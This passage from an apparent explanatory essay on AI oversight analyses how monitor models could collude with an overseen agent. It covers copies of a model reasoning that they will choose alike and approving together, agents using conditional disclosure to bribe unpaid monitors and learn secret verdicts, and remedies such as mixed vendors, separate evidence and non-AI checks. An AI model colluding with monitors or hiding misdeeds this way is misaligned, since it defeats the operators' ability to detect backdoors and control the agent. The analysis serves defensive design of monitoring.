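Flagging earns a monitor more points whatever the other monitor does, so by ordinary game theory both should flag. But if the two are copies of the same model, one might reason that the other faces the same case and will make the same choice. It would then compare only two outcomes, 5 points if both approve and 2 if both flag, and it would approve. Developers have no established way to train a model to treat its copy's choice as independent of its own.

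Drexler answers that an operator should count copies as a single source of information. He also points out that he claims only that collusion fails in some designs, so a design where it succeeds doesn't refute him. This is a fair defence of the theory, but an operator still needs to know which kind of design it has. The measured error correlations suggest that a panel of current models has fewer independent participants than it appears to. They don't show whether those models would keep an agreement. The Cooperative AI Foundation still lists the effect of similarity on collusion as a question it wants researchers to study.

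### Revealing secrets only to cooperators

Copies can predict each other because they are the same program. Different models might do something similar if they could inspect each other's programs. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 example, each player in a game like the one above submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different one.

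This works when the players know all the relevant facts. If they have secrets, a deal can still fail because revealing a secret may be dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war. One could avoid the war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other country could then attack.

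DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is *conditional disclosure*. Each player's program reveals its secret only to players whose programs are committed to the agreed plan, which includes revealing their own secrets. It reveals nothing to the rest and punishes them. They prove that this can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. These outcomes include efficient ones, in which no player can do better without another doing worse.

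A program that cooperates only if the others cooperate could keep checking forever, because the others are checking it too. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise simulate the others. The programs share a random signal, so they all take the unconditional option at the same time. A program that cheats can exploit this slightly, gaining at most about 0.2 points when ε is 1% and the maximum payoff is 10 points.

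Conditional disclosure would undo protections that depend on monitors being unable to prove what they know. Random wages, for example, deter bribes only while the agent can't tell paid monitors from unpaid ones. Suppose again that half the monitors are unpaid and the misdeed is worth 10 points to the agent.

An unpaid monitor has little reason to reveal its wage, because the agent would then offer it only a token bribe. With conditional disclosure, the agent can first commit to paying 5 points to any monitor that proves it is unpaid. The unpaid monitor then reveals its wage and hides the misdeed, and each side gains 5 points. The agent behaves when it meets a paid monitor. The agent's average gain rises from 0 to 2.5 points, and the operator would have to pay every monitor the full wage again to deter it.

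The card scheme would fail in the same way, and secret verdicts would lose much of their value. If the agent can verify that a monitor's program will approve the change, it has proof of that monitor's verdict before the vote takes place.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither AI systems nor human institutions can do this yet. An agent would have to prove that the program it shows controls its behaviour, and showing the program might give away the secret. One idea is a secure box in which copies of the agents read each other's code and report only what the programs permit. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Agents from different developers might still not understand commitments encoded in each other's weights.

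An isolated panel has no such box, so isolation also protects the operator's secrets. But monitors running on outside vendors' servers could eventually use trusted hardware as the box.

### Remedies and their costs

**Different developers and training data.** Hossain and colleagues got the most independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading commercial ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. Weaker monitors also cause more false alarms if one flag is enough to stop a change. Suppose a company makes 30,000 changes a day and 98% are harmless. A new monitor that wrongly flags 10% of the harmless changes would send engineers up to 2,940 more changes a day. Using several vendors also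 means showing the company's code to all of them.

The best outside model may depend on the task. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested judges against misleading cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. An auditor from the judge's own family corrected only part of the resulting bias, and the best choice of another family varied with the type of cue.

**Different evidence.** Zanolini's recommended rule approves a payment only if the monitors that approve it have read at least two independent sources. It wrongly blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counted votes, and both rules approved about 0.1% of frauds. On a code panel, one monitor could read the change, another the test results and a third the specification, though nobody has tested this arrangement. Each monitor would see less, so it could miss a bug visible only when all three are read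 together. Two sources that draw on the same database would count as one because they aren't independent.

Giving monitors separate evidence may make it harder for them to recognise a case they all want to approve. But if approval from two sources is enough to pass a change, one flag no longer stops it, so two colluding monitors can pass it. Code reviewers can avoid this by sending every flagged change to an engineer, which takes more of the engineers' time.

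**Randomised instructions.** Changing the prompt does little to reduce shared mistakes. Kohli's panel stayed at about two effective votes across three prompts and two temperature settings, and Hossain and colleagues found no more overlap between judges with the same prompt style than between judges with different ones. Randomising can still help when judges share a default, such as favouring the first answer. Awuni and colleagues' judges picked whichever answer came first 78% of the time. If every judge sees the answers in the same order, this bias pushes them all towards the same answer, but giving each judge its own random order turns it into separate errors that partly cancel out. Showing each judge both orders goes further but doubles the number of calls, and a judge whose choice changes with the order gives no usable verdict.

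Giving the verdicts random names would also disrupt a default that depends on a word or position, but it wouldn't affect monitors that understand which verdict lets the change through and prefer that verdict.

**Checks without AI.** In one of Zanolini's attacks, only the monitors that read the invoice would approve correct payments, so no rule for combining the twelve monitors could both resist a forged invoice and let these payments through. Adding a simple program that compared the payment with the vendor record solved this for every attack in the study, because planted text can't influence such a program. A forged record can still cause errors, and the program checks only the fields it was set up to compare.

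For payment software, the company could replay old transactions through the new code and stop the change if any total differs. Engineers would have to write this check and update it whenever a total is supposed to change. The check would also miss a backdoor that none of the old transactions triggers, so the company would still need monitors or people to read the code.
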